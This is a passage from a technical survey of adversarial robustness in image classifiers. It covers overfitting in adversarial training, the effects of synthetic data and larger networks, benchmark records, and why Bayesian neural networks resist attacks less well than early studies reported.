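A network that scores higher on attacked images than on clean ones is a sign that something has gone wrong. FGSM tests only one point in the perturbation set, chosen using the gradient at the original image, and training can succeed by making just that point harmless. Between the original image and that point, the loss might rise from 0.1 to 3 at the halfway mark and then fall back to 0.1. FGSM would miss this peak because it takes a single step, while PGD, with steps of 2/255, would find it. The network can also learn to infer the correct label from the perturbation, because the pattern that FGSM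 adds depends on the label.

This collapse, called catastrophic overfitting, is often sudden. Training can go well for many epochs (passes through the training data), and then, within a single epoch, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply.

Two papers from 2020 introduced ways to avoid it. *Fast Is Better than Free* starts the single step from a random point in the perturbation set, and stops training if accuracy under PGD collapses on a few training images. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* penalises differences between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random nearby point, so that the loss surface bends less sharply. Their RobustBench entries have 43.21% and 43.93% robust accuracy, close to Mądry's 44.04%, and use a much smaller network. One-step training can therefore nearly match Mądry's original version, which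 used seven steps, but the leading models use ten.

### Robust overfitting

Training with a strong attack causes a slower problem, overfitting. Rice and colleagues showed in 2020 that robust accuracy on the test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then declines while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In ordinary training, a network can usually go on fitting the training images without doing worse on new ones.

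Rice and colleagues proposed stopping training when robust accuracy peaks. To find the peak, researchers set some training images aside, attack them after every epoch and keep the version of the network that classifies the most of them correctly. The group found that early stopping alone matched the gains of nearly all the more elaborate methods of the time, including TRADES. Their own leaderboard entry, plain PGD training stopped early, has 53.42% robust accuracy against 53.08% for TRADES, though it uses a wider network. Much of the nine-point lead of TRADES over Mądry's network may therefore be due to when training stopped.

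Adversarially trained networks still resist attacks much better on training images than on test images. In *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a small network trained with standard adversarial training correctly classified 62.33% of the training images under PGD, but only 52.77% of the test images. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same gap for eight methods under equal conditions and found that it ranged from 2.9 to 10.4 points on CIFAR-10 and from 8.7 to 19.7 points on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

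A method can narrow the gap by doing worse on the training images, so a smaller gap does not guarantee a better model. This happened when Jin and colleagues increased the strength of a penalty meant to reduce overfitting. At a strength of 0.05, the gap was 8.17 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.5%. At 0.3, the gap was 5.12 points, but robust accuracy had fallen to 46.5%, below the 47.1% of the network without the penalty.

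In theory, overfitting can even be harmless. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified transformer on artificial data. Each input consists of one patch that carries a class signal of strength ‖μ‖ and several patches of random noise. If the signal is strong enough compared with the noise, and the limit τ on the change to each patch is moderate, the network can fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still have a robust test error of no more than

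$$\exp\!\Big(-C\, d\, \mathrm{SNR}^2 \big(1 - \tfrac{\tau}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\big)^2\Big)$$

where d is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. The bound gets worse as τ grows, and when τ reaches ‖μ‖ it equals 1 and promises nothing. Photographs do not divide so neatly into signal and noise, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 overfitting does real damage unless something counteracts it. What has counteracted it best is more data.

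### More data, larger networks and averaged weights

Training on more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set can make a network more robust. Two of the RobustBench entries from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) use the same network design but different training data. The network trained on CIFAR-10 alone has 57.14% robust accuracy and 85.29% clean accuracy. The one trained with additional photographs has 65.87% robust accuracy and 91.10% clean accuracy.

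Since 2021, the leading models have used synthetic images instead. These mostly come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. The generators learn from the same 50,000 images, so the leaderboard lists the resulting classifiers as using no extra data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images.

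Wu and colleagues varied the mix of real and synthetic images used to train a vision transformer. With real images only, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under PGD. With nine synthetic images for every real one, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on synthetic images alone worked nearly as well, with 73.6% accuracy under PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network only on synthetic images and got 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than any earlier model.

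A generator can help adversarial training even when it was trained on no new photographs. A plausible explanation is that a network trained on the same 50,000 images hundreds of times memorises how to resist attacks on those images, while a generator supplies images the network has not seen. Bartoldson and colleagues found that images from poorer generators helped less.

Larger networks also improve robustness, with diminishing returns. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) has four entries on the leaderboard that each use a million synthetic images. The smallest, a ResNet with 18 layers, has 56.66% robust accuracy. A WideResNet with 28 layers has 60.73%, a wider one with 70 layers has 64.20%, and one with 106 layers has 64.58%.

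Network size and training data have to grow together. The network that reached 70.69% has 267 million weights. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation by training a network with 79 million weights on more data. Training for longer also helps if there is enough data. When Wu and colleagues tripled the training time of their smaller transformer, its robust accuracy rose from 71.31% to 72.52%. Switching to a larger transformer without training longer gave 72.17%, and training the larger transformer for five times as long gave 74.97%.

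A cheaper improvement is weight averaging. Alongside the weights θ that training updates, the software keeps a running average:

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow \tau\,\bar{\theta} + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

With the common setting τ = 0.995, the averaged weights are roughly the mean of the weights over the last 200 steps, which smooths out the jumps between batches. These averaged weights become the final model. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), averaging raised one network's robust accuracy from 61.56% to 62.54% and its clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

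Adversarial weight perturbation, a method from 2020, attacks the network's weights as well as the images. Before each update it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, so that training favours networks whose loss stays low when the weights change a little. In tests by Jin and colleagues, adding it to TRADES raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.6% to 51.7% for a small network and from 52.7% to 56.2% for a larger one.

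### The record so far

The table follows the best scores on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All but the last row come from RobustBench.

| Year | Model | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | none | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | *Uncovering the Limits* | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
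| 2023 | *Better Diffusion Models* | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | synthetic | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Robust accuracy rose almost 22 points in the first two years after Mądry's result, but only nine in the next five. Each recent gain has also required much more computation, and the scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation is used.

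The transformer of Wu and colleagues is not on the leaderboard, which has no entry later than 2024. They tested it with AutoAttack themselves and compared the result with 71.07%, the top score on the leaderboard when they wrote. Their figure is probably about as reliable as the others in the table, because the model is a plain network with no component that would mask gradients.

Robustness is much lower on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. The best RobustBench entry whose robust accuracy nobody has substantially lowered dates from 2023 and has 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% robust and 82.45% clean accuracy. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, and its similar classes give the attacker many more wrong answers that a small perturbation can produce.

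For ImageNet, researchers usually set the limit at 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR. The highest AutoAttack score among the 30 listed models that Bunzel surveyed is 62.12%, from a network with the MeanSparse component, whose gains on CIFAR-10 disappeared under a better attack. Data made a large difference here too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a very large transformer trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion web images. The model beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points, which puts it at about 71%.

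### Variants from 2026

New versions of adversarial training still appear regularly and typically gain about one point. Jin and colleagues' method treats the weights as random quantities and penalises correlations between them. On CIFAR-10, it added 0.9 points to TRADES with a small network and 1.4 points with a larger one. When they combined it with adversarial weight perturbation, the small network gained 0.7 points and the larger one lost 0.3. The method added 0.4 points to a model trained with a million synthetic images.

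Luo and colleagues started from a method that also uses inverse adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the network more confident of the right answer. They noticed that these alterations often shift the network's attention from the object to the background. Removing the background's influence entirely does harm, because the background can be a useful clue, such as water behind a ship. Their method estimates whether each image's background helps or misleads, and corrects the training target accordingly. Compared with its predecessor, which treated all background as harmful, it raised robust accuracy from 53.10% to 54.56% on CIFAR-10, from 30.17% to 31.24% on CIFAR-100 and from 41.70% to 42.85% on ImageNet.

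These results are far from the record because the experiments use modest networks and little or no added data, which is a sensible way to compare methods. Added data has a much larger effect. Luo and colleagues reached 54.56% with a network design that reaches 67.31% on the leaderboard when trained with an older method and 20 million synthetic images. It is uncertain whether a one-point gain at the lower level would survive at the higher one. Jin's method added 0.4 points to a model with synthetic data, which suggests that the gain may shrink.

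### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually compare them with other robust models, which hides how much ordinary accuracy they give up. In VanillaBench, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with several kinds of ordinary ones:

- the best, the median and the median of the top ten on a public list of results, both with and without models that used extra training data
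- the best ordinary model up to the year in which the robust model appeared
- an ordinary network of the same design.

The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. One of the four settings limits the overall (Euclidean) length of the change, known as the ℓ2 norm, instead of the largest change to any colour value.

| Setting | Models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same design | Same design, exact matches only |
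|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On ImageNet, adversarially trained models lose an average of 17.9 points of accuracy relative to the best ordinary model, but 9.5 relative to the median one. Part of the larger gap arises because the best ordinary models use newer designs. Comparing models of the same design gives a closer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

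That comparison has weaknesses too. Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 models with ordinary counterparts, but 94 of these matches are approximate because nobody had published an ordinary result for the same design. A WideResNet with 40 layers, for example, stands in for one with 70. The CIFAR-100 average also looks too high. Bunzel gives a loss of 20.21 points for a model with 75.13% clean accuracy, which implies that its ordinary counterpart scores 95.34% on CIFAR-100. But 95.34% is the stand-in network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and an ordinary WideResNet with 28 layers gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The figure of 14.0 points from exact matches is therefore safer, although it is based on just ten models.

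The robustness ranking uses AutoAttack scores, so on CIFAR-10 it still puts MeanSparse first, based on a figure that has since been lowered. The losses of clean accuracy are unaffected because measuring them involves no attack.

In another respect, the comparison may favour the robust models. About a quarter of those for CIFAR used additional data, according to Bunzel, and many others trained on millions of synthetic images. The published results for ordinary networks of the same design mostly come from the original papers and the standard training set. An ordinary network trained with the same synthetic images would probably beat its published score, and the loss of accuracy from robust training would then be larger than the comparison shows.

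Adversarial training now reduces clean accuracy less than it once did, however. Mądry's network is 12.4 points below the best clean accuracy of 99.5%, the best plain network on the leaderboard is 5.8 points below it, and the transformer of Wu and colleagues is 3.7 points below. Clean and robust accuracy have risen together since 2019. The experiments with β show a trade-off between the two for a given network and data set, but better data and larger networks have improved both.

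### Attacks that transfer from robust models

Awad and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes a network a better surrogate, the model used to build adversarial examples in a transfer attack. They took four small ImageNet classifiers as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They used each surrogate to alter 2,000 images with an iterative attack designed to transfer between different kinds of network. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the altered images.

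| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Robust surrogates produced stronger attacks in both columns, and the difference was larger when the target was also robust. Robust targets classified almost half of the images correctly when the attack came from an ordinary network, but only about an eighth when it came from another robust network. The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for attacks from one kind on the other.

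The size of the perturbations limits what can be concluded from this. Awad and colleagues trained their models to resist changes of 2/255 and attacked them with changes of 16/255, eight times as large. White-box PGD at only 5/255 already left most of the robust models with 8% to 13% accuracy. Within the perturbation limit a model is trained for, transferred attacks cannot push accuracy below the true robust accuracy, which already accounts for every image in the perturbation set. The danger is to systems that rely on secret weights, since an attacker could use a published robust model as the surrogate.

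Awad and colleagues attribute the effect to which parts of an image the networks respond to. They mapped the pixels that contributed most to each network's decision in a photograph of an ostrich. In the ordinary network, these lay mostly in feather texture and patches of background, while in the robust one they traced the head, body and legs. Different robust networks seem to rely on the same visible parts of an object, so a perturbation that disguises those parts for one network disguises them for the others. The maps cover only a few images, but the explanation fits the results. It also suggests that designers who test a defence with transferred attacks should generate them on a robust network, because an ordinary surrogate can make a robust target look much safer than it is.

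## Why an ideal Bayesian network would have no adversarial examples

Adversarial training requires designers to choose a perturbation set in advance, and it gives little protection against changes outside that set. In theory, Bayesian neural networks avoid this problem because they train without attacks and should lose confidence on any input unlike the training data, however an attacker produced it. Gal and Smith proved in 2018 that an idealised network of this kind has no adversarial examples.

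### From one network to many

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights θ, although many other sets would fit the training images equally well. The resulting networks agree on the training images and may disagree elsewhere, which a single network cannot reveal. A Bayesian neural network keeps all of them and weights each by its plausibility:

1. The designer chooses a prior p(θ), a probability distribution over the weights before any training. The usual choice is a normal distribution around zero for each weight.
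2. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior, $p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$. The factor p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the correct training labels, so weights that fit badly end up with almost no posterior probability.
3. The prediction for a new input x is the average over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$$

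In practice, software draws several networks from the posterior and averages their outputs. If three networks give a photograph a 90%, 80% and 40% probability of being a cat, the prediction is 70%.

### Two sources of uncertainty

An averaged prediction of 50% can mean that every network finds the image ambiguous, or that the networks are individually confident and contradict each other. Entropy separates the two cases. The entropy of a prediction, $\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. The total uncertainty of a Bayesian network is then the sum of two parts:

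$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(y;\theta)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The expected data uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The mutual information is how much the true label would reveal about which networks are right. It measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. The table shows an example where the posterior has just two equally plausible networks.

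| Probability of "cat" from each network | Average | Total uncertainty | Expected data uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 90% | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |

Only the disagreement in the last row produces mutual information. A blurred photograph should give a result like the middle row, and an image unlike anything in the training data should give a result like the last row.

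The split between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clear-cut than the formula suggests. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call it a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the choice of model and input features. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists further objections, including that mutual information is not always highest under complete ignorance.

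### Three ways to approximate the posterior

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a deep network, so researchers approximate it.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples a network's weights by treating them as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape where low ground means high posterior probability. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while, records the position and repeats. With enough time, the recorded positions behave like true samples from the posterior, so researchers use HMC as the reference method. Feng and colleagues put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights, far below the number in leading image classifiers.

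Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It starts from a simple family of distributions, typically an independent normal distribution for each weight, and adjusts the means and spreads to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior. This doubles the number of values to train but works for large networks.

Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout switches off random units of the network at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time. It runs the same image through the network many times and uses the average of the outputs as the prediction and their spread as a sign of uncertainty.

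Both low-compute methods tend to underestimate uncertainty. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the posterior of a large network has many separate peaks, each a different way of fitting the data, and these methods usually explore only one. Dropout is particularly likely to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where a defence would need the uncertainty to be high.

### The theorem

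Gal and Smith consider a classifier with two classes whose output p, the probability of class 1, changes continuously with the input. They call a prediction confident if p is above 1 − t or below t, for some small threshold t such as 0.1. An adversarial example is then one of two things:

- an input far from the training data that nevertheless gets a confident prediction, such as a meaningless pattern labelled "cat"
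- a slightly altered copy of a confidently classified input that gets a confident prediction of the other class.

The theorem's first condition, invariance, is that the network's output stays the same under every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as shifting a photograph sideways. An invariant network that fits a training image perfectly also fits all its transformed versions, so these count as part of the training set in the proof. The second condition, uncertainty, is that mutual information rises quickly enough with distance from this enlarged training set.

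The proof goes as follows:

1. Every network in the posterior gives probability 1 to the correct label of every image in the enlarged training set, so their average does too. This requires that no image carries both labels.
2. Because the output is continuous, it cannot jump. Around each of these images there is a ball of some radius within which the prediction stays confident and keeps the same label. This is the lemma on which the theorem rests, and the balls are the safe regions.
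3. By the uncertainty condition, mutual information is above $\mathcal{H}(t)$ everywhere outside the safe regions. For t = 0.1, that is 0.469 bits, a level the two disagreeing networks in the table exceed.
4. Total uncertainty is at least as large as mutual information, because the other term in the formula cannot be negative. Outside the safe regions, the entropy of the prediction is therefore above $\mathcal{H}(t)$, which for two classes means that p lies between t and 1 − t.
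5. Every input is either inside a safe region, where the prediction is correct, or outside all of them, where it is not confident. Neither case fits the definition of an adversarial example.

### Why invariance matters

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a dataset for which the correct answer is always known. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere it lies on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then attacked it by moving points along their own sphere, which cannot change the true label. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere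 were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network in the same study shows how this can happen. Its boundary between the classes is an ellipsoid, given in suitably rotated coordinates z by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

The network classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients α lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of them lay outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was about 10^−20. For a random point on the inner sphere, each squared coordinate is around 1/500, so the weighted sum of squared coordinates is close to the average coefficient and the individual errors cancel. An attacker can move the point towards a single axis, where the sum depends on only one coefficient. If the first coefficient is 1.1, the inner point (1, 0, …, 0) gives a sum of 1.1, and the network assigns it to the outer sphere.

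A network whose output depends only on a point's distance from the centre cannot make this mistake. One training point from each sphere then determines the answer for all the others. Gal and Smith used the spheres to compare idealised models with and without this invariance:

| Model | New points on the spheres | Points far from both spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | can have adversarial examples | can be confident without reason |
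| Ordinary, rotation-invariant | correct | can be confident without reason |
| Bayesian | unsure unless close to a training point | unsure |
| Bayesian, rotation-invariant | correct | unsure |

Without invariance, the Bayesian model is safe but nearly useless, because it rejects most valid inputs. Comparing a new point with the nearest training points does not help, because points on the outer sphere are generally closer to the inner sphere's points than to each other, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out. In 500 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so two outer points are typically 1.84 apart, while an outer and an inner point are 1.64 apart.

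In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) tested Bayesian methods on the spheres, using 1,000 training points and a model whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. For each method, they searched the spheres for the point where it gave the wrong class the highest probability.

| Method | Average probability of the correct class, new points | Highest probability of the wrong class, under attack |
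|---|---|---|
| Single best fit | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Bootstrap (models trained on random resamples of the data) | 100.0% | 96.1% |
| Variational inference | 99.1% | 60.6% |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 97.6% | 55.8% |
| Monte Carlo sampling, symmetric prior | 100.0% | 34.1% |

Accurate sampling removed the false confidence, but the attacker still obtained the wrong label, with 55.8% confidence. Of the methods in the table, only the symmetric prior both kept the wrong class below 50% and restored full confidence on new points. This prior favours coefficients close to a common value, and therefore boundaries close to a sphere. The Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution to the posterior around its peak, held the wrong class to 49.9%, but it was just as unsure about ordinary new points. The symmetric prior's success supports the theorem's emphasis on invariance, but the researchers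 knew in advance which symmetry to build in. For photographs, nobody has a complete list of the transformations that leave the correct label unchanged.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns networks that meet its conditions, and Gal and Smith say they have not shown that any exist. Read strictly, the uncertainty condition is impossible to meet. At the edge of a safe region, continuity keeps the prediction at least 90% or at most 10%, so total uncertainty there, and therefore mutual information, is at most 0.469 bits. The proof still works if the condition requires only a total uncertainty of at least $\mathcal{H}(t)$ outside the safe regions. But the condition then amounts to assuming that the network is never confident outside the regions where it is right, which is most of what the theorem was meant to prove.

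A more practical problem is that the safe regions may be too small. Continuity guarantees that each has a radius above zero but gives no minimum. If moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most Ld, the radius is at least t/L, so with t = 0.1 and L = 100 the guaranteed radius is only 0.001. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. Unless the safe regions are that large or overlap to cover the whole perturbation set, an attacker can push an image out of them without changing what it shows.

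Outside the safe regions, the network avoids confident errors by giving uncertain predictions. This counts as success under Gal and Smith's definition, but an ideal defence has to give the right answer. If a few invisible changes to a photograph of a stop sign make the network unsure, the attacker has still disabled it. The theorem therefore guarantees at most that attacks can be reliably detected, and it implies high robust accuracy only if the safe regions are large.

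It is also doubtful that uncertainty rises away from the data as required. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give a simple counterexample. If the prior allows only two functions, which differ everywhere, a few training points rule one out and leave the model certain about every input, however far from the training data. To test real designs without approximation errors, they studied infinitely wide networks. Under suitable priors, these become Gaussian processes, which allow exact Bayesian inference. In a Gaussian process, a function called the kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs depend on each other.

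With a kernel that depends only on the distance between inputs, uncertainty was low near the data and high elsewhere. With the kernel of a standard ReLU network, uncertainty followed the data much less closely. In a test with handwritten digits, one model with the ReLU kernel was far more uncertain about an ordinary test digit than about a picture of clothing. Better approximations to the posterior would not solve this, because the inference was already exact. Gal and Smith accept that the result depends on the kernel, and note that the kernel of a network with sine activations approaches the distance-based one.

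D'Angelo and Henning also argue that uncertainty far from the data can conflict with good generalisation. On data with a repeating pattern, a prior with the repetition built in had about half the test error of the distance-based prior (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty no longer rose away from the data. Gal and Smith's two conditions can conflict in the same way. Building in knowledge of which inputs are equivalent makes the network confident over a wider area, and any mistake in that knowledge makes it confident where it should be unsure.

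### Experiments with near-ideal networks

Gal and Smith tested how closely a real network could approach the ideal, using images whose probability they could calculate. They trained a generator that turns points on a two-dimensional map into pictures of digits, defined a probability distribution over the areas of the map that held 0s, 1s and 4s, and drew 5,000 training images from it. They called this dataset Manifold MNIST, after the standard collection of handwritten digits. On these images, the mutual information of an HMC network rose as the probability of an image fell, as the theorem requires. Attacks on an ordinary network produced images of lower and lower probability, even while the images still resembled the originals.

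The researchers then attacked both networks with a momentum-based version of the gradient attack that won a 2017 competition, and compared it with random noise of the same size. The table shows how often each changed the label.

| ε (on a scale from 0 to 1) | HMC, attack | HMC, noise | Ordinary, attack | Ordinary, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

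At ε = 0.2, the attack succeeded a third as often on the HMC network as on the ordinary one and did little more damage than noise. The HMC network was also much less confident about the attacked images, with an average entropy of 0.59, against 0.03 for the ordinary network. But noise alone changed its answer on 23% of the images, compared with 3% for the ordinary network, so some of its resistance to the attack came with lower reliability when there was no attack.

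The attack was also weaker than it could have been. At each step, it followed the gradient of one network newly drawn from the posterior. The standard way to handle randomness in a defence is to average the gradients of many such networks. The 32% figure is therefore a minimum for what an attacker could achieve.

With Monte Carlo dropout, the uncertainty had "holes", areas far from the training data where mutual information fell to almost zero although the HMC network was unsure. Gal and Smith turned these holes into an attack that needs no gradients:

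1. Lay a grid over the two-dimensional map of digit images.
2. Ask the dropout network for its uncertainty about the image at each grid point.
3. Keep the points with low uncertainty that lie farthest from any training image, and generate their images.

In a small test with 15 images, 76% of the meaningless pictures made this way received a confident label, compared with 60% of those made by a one-step gradient attack. Combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, filled some of the holes. On ordinary MNIST digits, combining four networks reduced the momentum attack's success rate from 37% to 26% at ε = 0.1, but only from 91% to 79% at ε = 0.175.

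### Gradients that cancel on average

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) argued that the gradients of the networks in a Bayesian posterior cancel out, which would leave a gradient-based attack without a direction to follow. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) proved a more precise version of this result.

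Natural images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. The argument treats them as a thin surface, the data manifold, inside a much larger space:

1. A small step along the surface leads to another natural image with the same label. A network that fits the data perfectly gives the same output for both, so its gradient along the surface is zero.
2. There are no training images off the surface, so the gradient can take any value v in those directions. For every network with gradient v, there is another that fits the data equally well and has gradient −v.
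3. If the prior favours neither network, both have the same weight in the posterior, and their gradients cancel.

Suppose images have two pixels, the second of which is 0 in all the training data, and networks have the form $f(x) = g(x_1) + c\,x_2$. The data don't constrain c, and a prior centred on zero makes c and −c equally likely. A single network with c = 5 is easy to attack, because changing the second pixel by 0.1 shifts its output by 0.5. But c averages to zero across the posterior, so changing the second pixel doesn't shift the average output.

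The existence of opposite networks does not by itself prove that their weights balance, and Bortolussi and colleagues closed this gap with Gaussian processes. For a kernel that depends on the product x · x′ of two inputs, the average prediction is a weighted sum over the training points, $m(x) = \sum_i a_i\, g(x \cdot x_i)$. In a direction v at right angles to the surface, its slope is

$$v \cdot \nabla m(x) = \sum_i a_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0$$

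because v · xᵢ is zero for every training point. The result requires an infinitely wide network, independent normal priors on the weights, an average over the true posterior, and data that lie on a flat surface through the origin. For the gradient along the surface to vanish as well, the network must have almost no loss anywhere on it, which takes a very large amount of data.

In a test with data on a straight line, widening an HMC network from 16 to 512 units reduced the average gradient off the line from 0.056 to 0.013. In ordinary networks of the same sizes, this gradient fell from 0.434 to 0.123. The theory may also explain why the bootstrap failed on the spheres. According to Carbone and colleagues, resampling the training points makes the networks differ along the data surface, but the vulnerable directions point away from it.

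Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem does not rule out adversarial examples. It applies only to points on the surface, but PGD starts from a random point that is usually off the surface. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so an average gradient of 10^−9 in the right direction is as useful to an attacker as an average of 1. As in gradient masking, a zero gradient at an image does not limit the loss at a distance ε from it.

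The first experiments showed signs of masking. When Carbone and colleagues attacked an HMC network on handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, random changes reduced its accuracy to 85.0%, while PGD left it at 97.0%. A working attack should reduce accuracy more than random changes do. Feng and colleagues, who accept the theorem, later traced the reported robustness to errors in the attack code.

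## Bayesian networks under attack

Practical Bayesian networks resist well-built attacks no better than ordinary networks do. Early experiments suggested that they were more robust, but much of that evidence failed when Feng and colleagues re-tested it in 2024.

### Early claims and doubts

The first claims were that a system could detect attacks by refusing to answer when the networks in its posterior disagree. Feinman and colleagues built such a detector on Monte Carlo dropout in 2017, and Carlini and Wagner broke it the same year. Rawat and colleagues also reported good detection that year with four Bayesian methods, but they tested only handwritten digits and the one-step FGSM attack. In 2018 Smith and Gal, the two researchers behind the theorem on ideal networks, tried the harder task of telling cats from dogs in photographs. They reported that the mutual information of a 50-layer dropout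 network helped to detect a ten-step attack.

Early studies raised doubts about the robustness of Bayesian methods. In 2018 Grosse and colleagues attacked a Gaussian process classifier and manipulated its label and its uncertainty together. Gaussian processes don't rely on dropout, so dropout's poor approximation of the posterior could not be the only problem. In 2021 Blaas compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on digits and on FashionMNIST's small pictures of clothing, and found no difference in robustness.

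Other researchers claimed that Bayesian averaging protects the label itself. In the most striking result, the HMC network of Carbone and colleagues kept 97.0% accuracy under PGD.

### Faults in the attack code

Feng and colleagues re-examined the only four papers they knew of that had public code, had not already been refuted and claimed robustness for Bayesian networks. All four contained errors that made the defence look better than it was.

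All the code applied the softmax function twice. Softmax turns a network's scores z into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

An ordinary network outputs scores, so standard attack software applies softmax before it computes the loss. A Bayesian network has to average probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax. Applying softmax again flattens the probabilities. With ten classes, a probability of 100% for the correct class becomes 23%, and a probability of 0% becomes 8.5% if the network is certain of a wrong class. The loss can then vary only between 1.46 and 2.46, while the proper loss has no upper limit.

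Another error was to average the wrong thing. A Bayesian network answers with its average prediction, so the attacker should raise the loss of that average. Carbone and colleagues instead computed the loss gradient of each network and averaged the gradients. If network k gives the correct class a probability pₖ, the proper gradient is

$$\nabla_x\Big(-\log \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_k p_k\Big) = \sum_k \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla_x(-\log p_k)$$

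The proper weighting gives most weight to the networks that still support the correct answer. A plain average weights every network equally, so the networks that the attack has already fooled dominate because they have the largest gradients. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 99% and another gives it 1%. Their loss gradients with respect to the scores have sizes of 0.01 and 0.99, so a plain average almost entirely follows the second network, although attacking it further gains nothing. The proper weights are 0.99 and 0.01, which make the two contributions equal.

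Carbone's networks also produced very large scores. As in other cases of gradient masking, numerical overflow made the gradient exactly zero for a large share of the images. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while building the attack, then tested the resulting images on the unmodified network.

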